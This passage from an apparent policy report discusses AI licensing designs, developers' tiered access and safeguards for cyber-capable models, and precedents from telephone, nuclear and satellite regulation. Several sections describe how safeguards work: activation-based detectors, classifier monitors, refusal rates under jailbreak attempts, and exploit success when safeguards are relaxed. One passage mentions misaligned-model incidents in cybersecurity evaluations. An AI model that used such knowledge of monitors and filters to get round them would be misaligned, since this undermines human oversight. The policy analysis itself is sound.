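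A common ceiling on capability would reduce both advantages. Suppose no holder may sell a model above the ceiling, or use it for research, until the regulator raises the ceiling for everyone at the end of the six months. A would earn nothing extra from finishing early, and could spend the time testing its model. B and C would finish just as the ceiling rose, and might be tempted to test less to avoid starting late. The regulator would therefore have to demand the same evidence from all three, even if B and C then had to wait longer. Until the ceiling rose, nobody would have the better model, including hospitals that might have used it to treat patients.

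Different numbers would make the divided design look better or worse, but it would still not restrict A's research. A regulator could combine the designs by applying identical rules to training, research and internal use, and giving each company a separate field for sales. The identical rules would provide most of the safety benefit. Separate fields would then be useful mainly for keeping too many industries from depending on one company.

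### How Anthropic and OpenAI limit access

Developers already limit their own products by customer and by use. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic had used the same arrangement in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anyone can use Fable. A detector monitors activity inside the model and flags anything related to hacking. A separate AI model examines the flagged conversation and helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic says that on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Mythos relaxes some safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to certain US organisations.

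The safeguards make a large difference. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic did not report cyber results for Fable, because the safeguards fired consistently in these tests and left it performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The company says getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

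Some customers can also get results from Mythos without being able to give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. A person must approve each repair. The product gives the customer no way to ask Mythos for an attack.

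OpenAI limits Astra in a similar way. The public version can check code for security faults but does not create exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme were due to get the model first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for an even smaller group of testers.

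OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for jobs such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

OpenAI measured how often its previous generation of models completed advanced hacking requests. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue access, which removes the outer filters, completed 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the general model had learned to refuse these requests. A regulator that inspected only the filters would have missed the model's learned refusals, which were the more important safeguard.

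Refusals can also fail. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company also uses separate filters and monitoring.

### What a regulator could copy

The checks on customers would be the easiest part to copy. For Daybreak, OpenAI uses identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions to approved uses and legal declarations. Since September it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys. OpenAI limits the programme to defensive work on systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, according to its help page. A regulator could put that rule into a licence almost unchanged. Anthropic normally keeps data on the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, and a licence could require this too.

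A regulator could also require developers to treat some customers more cautiously than others. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high risk. A product like Claude Security may be enough for customers who need only a repaired program, and the developer doesn't have to trust those customers as much.

Letting the companies alone decide who qualifies would be unwise. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access gives them a new kind of power over the security industry. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune which organisations were testing Astra's full abilities. If a developer gives one security firm access and turns down a competitor, the competitor may lose business without learning why. A regulator could publish the criteria, hear appeals and apply the same rules to every licence holder. Common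 rules would also make it harder for a customer that one developer rejected for a good reason to get the same help from another.

Tiered access probably won't slow the race between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have been limiting access while releasing new models every few months. The limits control what outsiders can do with a finished model, but the developer can still use the unrestricted version for research.

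### Loosening and tightening the limits

Limits on use can change quickly. Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations, then released a model of the same class to the public less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The public model had new safeguards, so the release was not simply a change of mind.

Anthropic has since relaxed those safeguards. According to iClarified (2026), the company expected the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% fewer times per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. The biology safeguards interfere 85% less often with harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Fable 5.1 will also check source code for security flaws for any user, a task the earlier safeguards restricted.

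A regulator could let developers improve their filters freely but require approval before they allow a new kind of task. A filter that stops blocking a student's question about cells has become more accurate without putting anyone in more danger. Letting every user search for security flaws is riskier, because attackers can search too.

New evidence can also justify tighter limits. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. A licence could specify in advance what would happen after a serious incident. For example, the developer might have to restrict a model to vetted customers again until it had found and fixed the cause.

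The regulator could start with narrow permissions and widen them once independent testers had tried and failed to break the safeguards. But a clean test record is weak evidence about rare failures. If testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. A million similar attempts by users could still include as many as about 3,000 successes, and real attackers may think of methods that the testers did not.

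A licence also has to specify what happens if the regulator is slow. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government's evaluators a legal deadline and let a developer release its model without penalty if the evaluators missed it. Under a licence, the existing limit would normally stay in force until the regulator changed it. That seems right for releasing model weights, since a mistaken release could not be undone.

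But delay can do harm in other cases. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use models with published weights and remove the guardrails. The regulator might therefore let a limit on defensive work expire if it missed its own deadline, but never a limit on publishing weights.

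### Can a general-purpose system have a field of use?

Giving each developer its own field would work only if the regulator could tell one field from another. A drug has a fairly definite purpose, but a model that summarises patients' records can also repair a hospital's payroll software, draft its contracts and analyse its research data. If developer A may serve only hospitals and rewrites a hospital's appointment system at its request, it is doing work that the regulator had reserved for developer B.

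Experience with cybersecurity suggests that sorting requests is hard even within one subject. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise, because cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses. Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless requests because Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin. A filter for "hospital work" would have a much vaguer target. If it were too strict, hospitals would lose useful help, and if it were too loose, A would take some of B's business.

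If the regulator defined each licence's field by customer, it could avoid judging requests. A could sell anything to a hospital but nothing to a software firm. This rule is easier to check, but a hospital group might resell its access, or a software firm might buy a clinic. B would also lose business whenever a hospital used A's model for programming.

Defining the field by product would give a clearer boundary. Developer A might sell a tool that drafts medical notes from a doctor's recordings and accepts no other instructions, much as Claude Security only scans code and suggests repairs. But hospitals would lose the flexibility of a general-purpose model. They might have to buy separate tools for notes, contracts and research, even though any one of the underlying models could do all three.

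The objection is less serious if the fields are meant to divide income, because a boundary that kept 95% of A's sales out of B's field would protect B fairly well. The objection is much more serious if the fields are meant to contain a dangerous ability. If a safeguard independently stopped 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, someone who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting help at least once.

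## What happened when other industries tried this?

Governments have tried most parts of this scheme in other industries. The closest precedent for giving each AI developer a separate field is probably the 1984 break-up of the US telephone monopoly, which left seven companies with a region each and a list of markets they could not enter. Britain licensed only two companies to run fixed telephone networks. US nuclear regulators wrote competition conditions into reactor licences, and the US office that licenses private imaging satellites adjusts its limits according to what foreign companies can offer. None of these cases involved a general-purpose product or a dangerous race to build one, so they are better evidence about how limits weaken over time than about whether limits make a race safer.

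### The seven regional Bell companies

In 1982 AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, settled a government antitrust case by accepting a court order called the Modification of Final Judgment. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, by one of AT&T's lawyers, describes the division that followed. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local networks, which were monopolies, to seven new regional companies. It kept long-distance service and manufacturing, where it had competitors.

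According to the IT Law Wiki, the decree barred the regional companies from selling long-distance service, making telephones or network equipment, or providing information services. They also couldn't sell anything outside telecommunications, and the wiki's example is a cafeteria on company premises.

A long-distance company could reach most of its customers only through a regional company's wires. If the regional company sold long-distance calls too, it could give its rivals bad connections, or overcharge its local customers and use the money to undercut those rivals. The previous section's example of an AI developer entering accounting raises the same worry. But nobody designed the decree to slow research, so we can't use its history to judge whether a narrower market makes a company more careful.

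The decree also had to define who it covered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Modification of Final Judgment* treats an organisation as AT&T's affiliate if the two are under common ownership or control, and defines ownership as more than 50% of the equity. A licence for AI developers would need a similar definition, or a company could move its forbidden business into an affiliate.

A regional company could get a ban lifted by showing that there was no substantial possibility it would use its monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter. Companies began petitioning at once, and Harold Greene, the judge who supervised the decree, decided thirteen petitions in a single ruling in 1984. He was willing to let the companies enter some outside businesses through separate subsidiaries that borrowed on their own credit. Together, these businesses could bring in no more than 10%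 of a company's net revenue.

A revenue limit like this may suit AI better than a list of forbidden products. A developer licensed to serve hospitals could also do a little work for software firms, and the regulator would only have to check its accounts. But like giving each developer a separate field, the limit would do more to divide income than to contain a dangerous ability.

The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still needed, as Judge Stephen Williams of the appeals court recalled in a 1993 opinion. Motions to remove all the bans followed its first report, and Greene (1987) considered the motions together in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*. He dropped the ban on businesses outside telecommunications but kept those on long-distance service and manufacturing. The appeals court later told him to reconsider the ban on information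 services. He lifted it in 1991, and the 1993 opinion upheld his decision.

Companies also fought over individual waivers. NYNEX, which served New York and most of New England, appealed the refusal of a single waiver, and Judge Laurence Silberman wrote the appeals court's opinion in 1990.

Information services were especially hard to define. Voice mail was a natural addition to a telephone line, but it counted as an information service, so the regional companies could not sell it until Greene allowed it in 1988. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a service falls within a licence far more often, because a general-purpose model has many more uses than a telephone line.

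Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and Greene formally terminated it, as Tech Monitor reported. The Act let a regional company sell long-distance service outside its own region immediately. Inside its region, the company first had to open its local network to competitors by meeting a checklist of 14 requirements, such as leasing them parts of the network and letting customers keep their numbers when they switched. It then applied, state by state, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had 90 days to decide and had to consult the Justice Department.

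The FCC rejected five applications from Bell companies to sell long-distance service before it approved one, for New York, in December 1999. That was nearly four years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the last approval came in December 2003.

This conditional route seems a better model for AI than the original bans, because it gave a company a reason to do what its competitors needed. An AI developer might earn a broader licence by giving outside evaluators full access to its internal models. But the FCC could measure how quickly a regional company connected a rival's customers, whereas an AI regulator can't measure safety directly.

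The separation between local and long-distance companies did not last. SBC, one of the original seven local companies, bought AT&T in 2005, and the U.S. District Court (2007) approved the merged company's settlement with the Justice Department. By then many people made long-distance calls on mobile phones at no extra charge, so there was much less reason to keep the two businesses separate.

### Britain's two licensed networks

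Mercury Communications began in 1981 as an experiment in competition. Its founders were the telecoms company Cable & Wireless, Barclays bank and the oil company BP, according to *History of Mercury Communications*. It received its first licence in 1982 and became a full public operator in 1984, the year the government sold just over half of British Telecom (BT).

The British government said that for seven years it did not intend to license any company other than BT and Mercury to provide basic telephone services over fixed links. Peter Lilley, the trade and industry secretary, recalled this commitment in Parliament when the period ended (Hansard, 1990). The duopoly policy, as it was called, was meant to give Mercury time to build a network and become a serious competitor, according to a study published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications regulator.

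The strategy "largely failed", according to the study. By 1991 BT had lost only 4% of its market share, mostly in the profitable international business market. Mercury itself was doing quite well. Accountancy's *The market, the monopoly and Mercury* (1990) reports a pre-tax profit of £66 million on a turnover of £492 million, a margin of about 13%. Mercury had 12% of international calls and half of the international digital lines that companies leased for their own use.

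Mercury pursued the most profitable customers and left most households with BT. This was sensible for a small company that had a few years' protection from other new entrants. A government that licensed two or three AI developers might get the same result, with one developer serving nearly everybody and the others a few rich customers.

Competition's effect on prices is harder to judge because BT's licence also limited how much it could raise its main charges. From 1984 the average increase had to stay 3 percentage points below inflation, and from 1989 it had to stay 4.5 points below. Over the seven years, these limits implied a fall of roughly a fifth after inflation. Customers would have gained from the limits even without Mercury. But *Accountancy* credits Mercury with pushing BT to become more efficient, so competition may have made the limits easier to meet.

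This suggests that competition between two AI licence holders may not keep prices down, and that the regulator might also have to set prices. Pricing access to a model whose quality changes every few months is much harder than pricing a telephone call.

Lilley's consultation paper of November 1990 reversed the presumption against new entrants. It proposed that the government grant new licences unless it had specific reasons to refuse, and that newcomers not have to serve the whole country as BT did, Tech Monitor reported. The final policy of March 1991 let the regulator introduce number portability, so that customers could keep their telephone numbers when they changed networks, according to Hansard (1991).

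At the same time, the government barred BT from sending entertainment television over its lines for at least seven years. Tech Monitor named the cable companies as the most obvious winners, because they could build their own networks and sell both television and telephone service. Britain had replaced its limit on the number of licence holders with a limit on the scope of the largest holder's licence. An AI regulator could do the same by licensing every developer that met the standard and restricting only a developer that had become dominant.

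Companies responded quickly, and by July the government had received five formal applications and more than 20 strong expressions of interest (Hansard, 1991). But newcomers still faced obstacles once they were allowed to enter. Cable London claimed 8,000 telephone subscribers after two years of laying cable, according to the Financial Times' *Duopoly challenge in UK telephone services* (1992). The newspaper thought the most serious obstacle was the fee newcomers had to pay BT for every call to a BT customer.

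A new AI developer wouldn't need its rivals to connect its customers, since anyone with an internet connection can reach it. But it might need to rent computing power from a company that also builds or finances a competing model. If so, a licence alone might not help it much, and the regulator would have to look at the rental terms.

Ofcom's *Strategic Review of Telecommunications Phase 1 consultation document* estimates that retail telecoms revenue grew by 240% in real terms between 1984 and 2002. Mobile phones and the internet also came into mass use in those years, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the growth came from the 1991 decision to open entry.

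The government kept its seven-year promise, which must have reassured Mercury's investors. A promise of that length would be reckless in AI because the technology changes so quickly. Seven years before 2026, OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent one-page story.

### Competition conditions on nuclear reactors

In the 1970s, American electricity companies expected nuclear plants to produce cheap power, but a small town's utility could not afford to build one. A large company that owned both a reactor and the local transmission lines might refuse to share either and then take over the town's customers. Section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act gave the nuclear regulator a way to prevent this.

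The regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent each application for a commercial reactor to the Attorney General for advice. It then had to decide whether the licensed activities would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If so, it also had to consider the public interest, including the area's need for power. Under the U.S. Code's *Antitrust provisions governing licenses*, it could grant the licence as requested, refuse it, withdraw or amend it, or add whatever conditions it thought appropriate.

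Any company that met the safety rules could apply, and there was no limit on the number of licences. The usual conditions required the holder to carry other utilities' power over its lines, supply them with backup power, or let them buy part of the plant. In 1982, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order that Alabama Power offer a share of its Farley nuclear plant to a rural electricity cooperative.

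These conditions left the holder free to enter any market, unlike a line-of-business restriction, but stopped it from keeping an important resource to itself. Hadshar and Davidson's suggestion that a leading AI developer sell its rivals access to good models follows the same logic. Unlike sharing power lines with a neighbouring town, sharing an AI model could help someone build a weapon, so an AI regulator would have to be more careful about what it made a developer share.

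To limit delay, Congress also let the Commission grant construction permits for some applications before it had finished the antitrust review. The U.S. Code required any such permit to contain conditions that would give full effect to later findings. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer start work while officials were still deciding which markets it might enter. Doing the same while a safety question was unresolved would be much riskier, because harm might occur before officials reached a finding.

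The main weakness of the review was its timing. The Commission looked at competition when a company applied to build a reactor, and again when the company applied to run it if the situation had changed significantly. The plant then operated for decades, and in 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission did not have to repeat the review when it renewed a licence. The court relied partly on a congressional report that excluded applications to "extend or 'review' a license", reading "review" as a probable misprint for "renew", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993).

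In 1999, companies that wanted to transfer a reactor licence argued that the law did not authorise antitrust review of transfers, according to a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission later agreed. A company could therefore gain a dominant position by acquiring existing licences, without the antitrust review it would have faced as the original applicant.

An AI licensing authority could easily repeat this mistake. If it examined a developer's market power only when the company first applied, it would miss a later merger with a rival or an exclusive deal with a cloud provider. A change of ownership should probably trigger a new review of the licence, and the law would have to provide for this clearly.

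Congress ended antitrust reviews for nuclear licence applications filed on or after 8 August 2005. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations and Elimination of Antitrust Reviews* (2005) changed the agency's rules to match. The change did not cancel conditions in older licences.

By then the reviews served little purpose. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, and the Justice Department could still sue a power company under the ordinary antitrust laws. In 1996 the federal energy regulator had also required owners of transmission lines, including those without a reactor, to carry their competitors' power. That rule makes it hard to measure what the licence conditions achieved, because utilities without such conditions had to open their lines too.

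The Commission's staff were mainly experts in reactor safety, so it made sense to get the Attorney General's advice on competition. An AI licensing authority has a similar reason to seek outside advice, because people who can tell whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon may know very little about hospital software prices.

### Satellite limits that follow foreign supply

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses private satellites that take pictures of the Earth. For years it wrote permanent limits into licences after private discussions with other departments. In 2019 it proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security and publishing the conditions for each group. Companies complained that nearly every commercial system would count as high-risk.

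The final rule used a different test. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) explains that the old limits had worked when American companies were often the only source of satellite images, but foreign competition had made many of those limits useless. In 2006 there were 25 US licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 US licences, and more than 250 more foreign systems had begun operating or were planned. NOAA barred American radar satellites from taking images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies sold images at 0.24 metres.

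The rule therefore asks who else can supply the same data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who already supplies similar data | Limits on the holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Someone outside the US licensing system, such as a foreign company | Only the standard conditions |
| 2 | Only other US licence holders | Must also obey temporary orders to stop collecting or distributing images, and needs the owner's consent to photograph another satellite in detail |
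| 3 | Nobody | As in Tier 2, plus any special temporary conditions |

Data counts as similar if a customer could use one product in place of the other. NOAA compares features such as resolution and how often a satellite can return to the same place, and its *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2024) provides benchmarks for these comparisons. The Commerce Department can move a system to a less restrictive tier when foreign technology catches up, but it can't move one to a stricter tier just because a foreign supplier has disappeared.

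A special condition on a Tier 3 satellite normally lasts one year and can be extended twice, by a year each time. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for more time, and neither can delegate the request. The government is supposed to use the delay to protect itself, for example by learning to hide its activities from the new kind of camera.

The rule also gives officials 60 days to decide on a complete application. If they miss the deadline, the applicant can ask for its licence, and they must grant it within three days unless both sides agree to more time or officials have specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break the rules. Presuming in the applicant's favour would be dangerous for a powerful new AI model, since a lack of evidence might only mean that nobody had tested the model properly.

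The expiry dates led NOAA to remove 39 of the first special conditions when they reached their three-year limit in July 2023. Satellites could then use certain imaging modes over all but 1% of the Earth's surface. These figures come from the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*, which also reports that the average time to issue a licence had fallen from 48 days in 2020 to 14. According to Breaking Defense, the Defense Department had insisted on limiting radar resolution. It kept a few conditions and has to justify them again every year.

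The announcement came from the agency that wrote the rule, so it is not an independent assessment, and the agency did not explain in it whether the military had used the three years to prepare. Still, officials removed most of the limits on schedule, and governments often fail to remove limits when a rule has no end date.

The war with Iran in 2026 showed that the government could get companies to restrict images without using the rule. In March the satellite companies Planet Labs and Vantor restricted their images of the Middle East, and both said that no government had ordered them to, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April Planet began withholding new images indefinitely. AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) reported that the US government had asked the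 industry to do so.

In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images. But in late November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported limits on satellite images at the US government's request, including images of Gaza and southern Lebanon, which help people assess harm to civilians.

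The government is the industry's main customer, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, so it can ask for things it could not order a Tier 1 company to do. A request also lacks the expiry date and published reasons that the companies won in 2020. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit group, told Space.com in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the blackout seemed to have less effect on the battlefield than on what the American public could learn. Planet's pictures had earlier revealed the damage to an Iranian school.

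Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same places. The House intelligence committee still asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to plan broader regulation of the industry. Officials had loosened the rules in 2020 because foreign suppliers offered such imagery, but Congress evidently gave that reason less weight once American bases were under attack.

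Applying the satellite test to AI would mean regularly checking what foreign models and models with published weights can do, and dropping limits that no longer stop anyone from getting a capability. This is sensible for many commercial uses. If a foreign model already finds software flaws as well as an American one, barring American hospitals from using the American model to check their own software protects nobody.

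The test works badly for the worst dangers. Once a foreign company sells a picture of an airbase, a second seller adds little to what an enemy knows. But a second source of help with a biological weapon could add a lot, because it might be cheaper, easier to use or better at explaining the difficult steps. If a regulator dropped its limit as soon as one foreign model gave similar help, it would also lose its reason to ask other countries to impose one.

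### What carries over to AI

Limits in these industries lasted for years because the products changed slowly enough for judges and officials to keep up. AI developers release new models every few months, so even the satellite rule's three-year conditions seem long for AI. A regulator could shorten the timetable, but it would then need staff who could review the evidence in that time.

The cases are most useful for commercial limits, where a mistake costs money and a later decision can correct much of the damage. They offer little help with irreversible mistakes. The nuclear regulator handled those separately, and a company could not avoid a reactor safety rule by showing that it faced plenty of competition.

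| | The other industries | What could transfer to AI | What probably would not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Speed of change** | Britain fixed its policy for seven years, and the long-distance ban lasted well over a decade | Expiry dates, and a duty to justify each extension | Long promises about who may compete, and reviews every three years |
| **Generality of the product** | Officials could usually tell a local call from a long-distance one, but struggled to define information services | Separate subsidiaries, and limits on the share of income from outside a field | A judge or official deciding on each new use |
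| **Foreign supply** | Foreign companies could not easily replace local telephone wires, but could sell satellite pictures | Regular checks on which abilities people can get elsewhere | Dropping a limit on mass-casualty weapons because one foreign model lacks it |
| **Scale of possible harm** | The telephone rules and reactor antitrust conditions dealt with high prices and unfair treatment, and satellite limits with military secrets | Provisional permission to enter a market while a review continues | Automatic approval of a dangerous model when officials miss a deadline |

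## Do such licences protect incumbents?

While Britain licensed only two telephone networks, the older one kept nearly all its customers. Critics of AI licensing expect it to protect established companies even if the law admits every qualified applicant.

When GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that governments couldn't enforce a licensing law, and that trying to would leave the technology in fewer hands.

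They also pointed out that a malicious developer can ignore the law. Governments could make data centres report any customer who uses a lot of computing power, but the amount needed to train a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, had cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for 60 days. They thought licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

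Falcon was much less capable than GPT-4, so a law aimed at the frontier would not have covered it. A few years could also be valuable if people used them to repair software or prepare for new biological threats. But if the objection is even partly right, the law would burden honest small companies while the most dangerous developers evaded it.

### How licensing could concentrate the industry

Kapoor and Narayanan worried about products that share a model. Thousands of apps already ran on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit that flaw in all of them.

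Suppose 1,000 apps each depend on one model, and every model has a 10% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. On average, 100 apps fail each year, however many models there are. But the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 10% if they share a single model, and one in 100,000 if they are split among five models that fail independently. Licensing might make failures less independent, because models trained to pass the same tests may have the same flaws. Giving each developer its own field would increase the risk within an industry, because every hospital, for example, would rely on the same model.

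Shared models can spread bad judgements too. If one employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, she can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if every employer uses the same model.

Kapoor and Narayanan also feared that a few developers would gain too much influence over what chatbots may discuss and what their users come to believe. Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can reduce misinformation, bias and harmful content, and that licensing chatbots would damage this competition. This is a fair argument against licensing chatbots to regulate what they say. It has little force against licences meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks, because competing sources can correct a false news story but can't undo the release of instructions for a weapon.

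The last worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it supervises. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the lobbying for licences could already be seen as an example. If the lobbying succeeded, they expected AI companies to dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind take part in joint evaluations and publicly commit to common capability thresholds. A company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. For example, a company might sincerely recommend that every developer use a monitoring method that it has already built but that its rivals might need a year to copy.

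Some supporters of licensing accept much of this criticism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, by a contributor to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, predicts that some form of licensing will be necessary but calls the complaint about barriers to entry reasonable. It recommends seeking detailed advice from academics and civil society before adopting licences, and adding separate rules against abuses of market power. Under its proposals, developers would also stay liable for some harms even if they had met every licence condition, which would give them a reason to do more than the conditions require.

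Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations to build and evaluate the most advanced models. Open admission would permit this, but a university might not be able to afford to apply.

### What compliance costs a small developer

Fixed compliance costs are probably the most direct way for licensing to favour large companies, because a safety case or a secure data centre costs roughly the same whether a model has one million users or a hundred million. Kapoor and Narayanan did not discuss these costs.

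No government has yet issued a licence of this kind, so the figures below are invented. Suppose each developer spends $50 million a year on compliance.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly income from AI | $40 billion | $500 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of income | 0.125% | 10% |
| The same, if the government pays $40 million of each developer's cost | 0.025% | 2% |
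| The same, if a levy on income pays for both developers | 0.25% | 0.25% |

A small developer with a 10% profit margin would lose its whole profit to compliance, while a large one would lose little of its profit. Delay would also hurt the small developer more. A large company can sell its older models while the regulator examines a new one, but a start-up with no other product and bills of $40 million a month would spend $240 million during a six-month wait for a decision.

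The usual reply is that the law should apply only to large developers. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts summarise it, would cover companies that train very large models only if their income is above that of the small developer in the table. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither proposal requires a licence, but a licensing law could use the same thresholds.

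A threshold based on income creates a sudden jump. A company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would have to find another $50 million, and might prefer to stop growing or sell itself to a bigger rival. The regulator could avoid this by phasing in the duties.

Falling training costs create a harder problem if compliance costs stay the same. On the trends in *Certified Safe*, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in four years. Spending $50 million on compliance would add only 5% to the first developer's training bill, but it would be nearly 13 times the later developer's. A licensing threshold based on income or computing power might not cover the later developer, while one based on capability would require it to pay the $50 million.

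So the choice of threshold alone can't both keep the market open and cover every dangerous model. Cheaper compliance would help with both. The regulator could publish its tests, run them free for small applicants and lend those applicants secure computing facilities. A levy on income would also spread the cost more fairly. In the example, the large developer would pay nearly $99 million and the small one just over $1 million. However, a regulator that got almost all its money from one company might hesitate to shut that company down, so the government should probably guarantee the regulator's budget.

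The cost of computing power, more than compliance, probably keeps most companies out of frontier AI today. A developer that can't raise $1 billion for computing power can't build a frontier model, with or without a licence. The objection that licences protect incumbents is therefore fairly weak against a narrow law now, but it will get stronger as training becomes cheaper or if officials extend the law to ordinary models.

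### What separate fields do to prices

Low fees and open admission would do little for customers if each licence then gave its holder a monopoly in one field.

A standard textbook model of competition between a few firms gives a rough estimate of how much more customers might pay. Suppose there are three developers and three fields, each with one million potential users. The most that users would pay for a year's access is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and serving each user costs $200. Each supplier in a field decides how many users to serve, given how many its rivals serve. With *n* suppliers in a field, the price settles at (1,000 + 200*n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars.

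| Licences | Suppliers in each field | Yearly price | Users served in each field | Each developer's yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical for all | 3 | $400 | 600,000 | $120 million |
| Two fields each | 2 | $467 | 533,000 | $142 million |
| One field each | 1 | $600 | 400,000 | $160 million |

Separate fields raise the price by half, and a third of the users go without. The developers earn a third more profit, so they may well lobby to keep the arrangement. Fierce price competition would widen the price gap, because even two suppliers might then charge little more than $200. Free models with published weights would narrow it by giving customers an alternative.

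A monopolist also has less reason to improve its product, because nobody else can take its customers. Separate fields are meant to calm the race by weakening this same incentive, so the regulator would get some caution along with higher prices and slower improvement. That looks like a poor trade-off, since separate fields would leave the race in research mostly untouched.

Giving every licensee the same limits avoids most of these problems. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a version of this in her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026 but had not introduced as a bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a public charter, much as a national bank does. Chartered companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure behind them, but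 not both. They could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.

The framework combines a licence with line-of-business restrictions but doesn't divide customers among the AI companies, so any of them could sell a model to any hospital. The restrictions would still protect incumbents in other industries. For example, AI developers couldn't open banks to compete with existing ones. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trained its own models would need a charter.

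### Why developers can't divide the market themselves

In the United States, companies that privately agreed to take separate fields would risk prosecution. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But Felstead explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets as illegal "per se", without considering whether they did any good.

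Felstead gives the example of two AI developers agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. Even if they did this to avoid wasteful duplication, they would probably still be liable under antitrust law. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges in antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can also sue.

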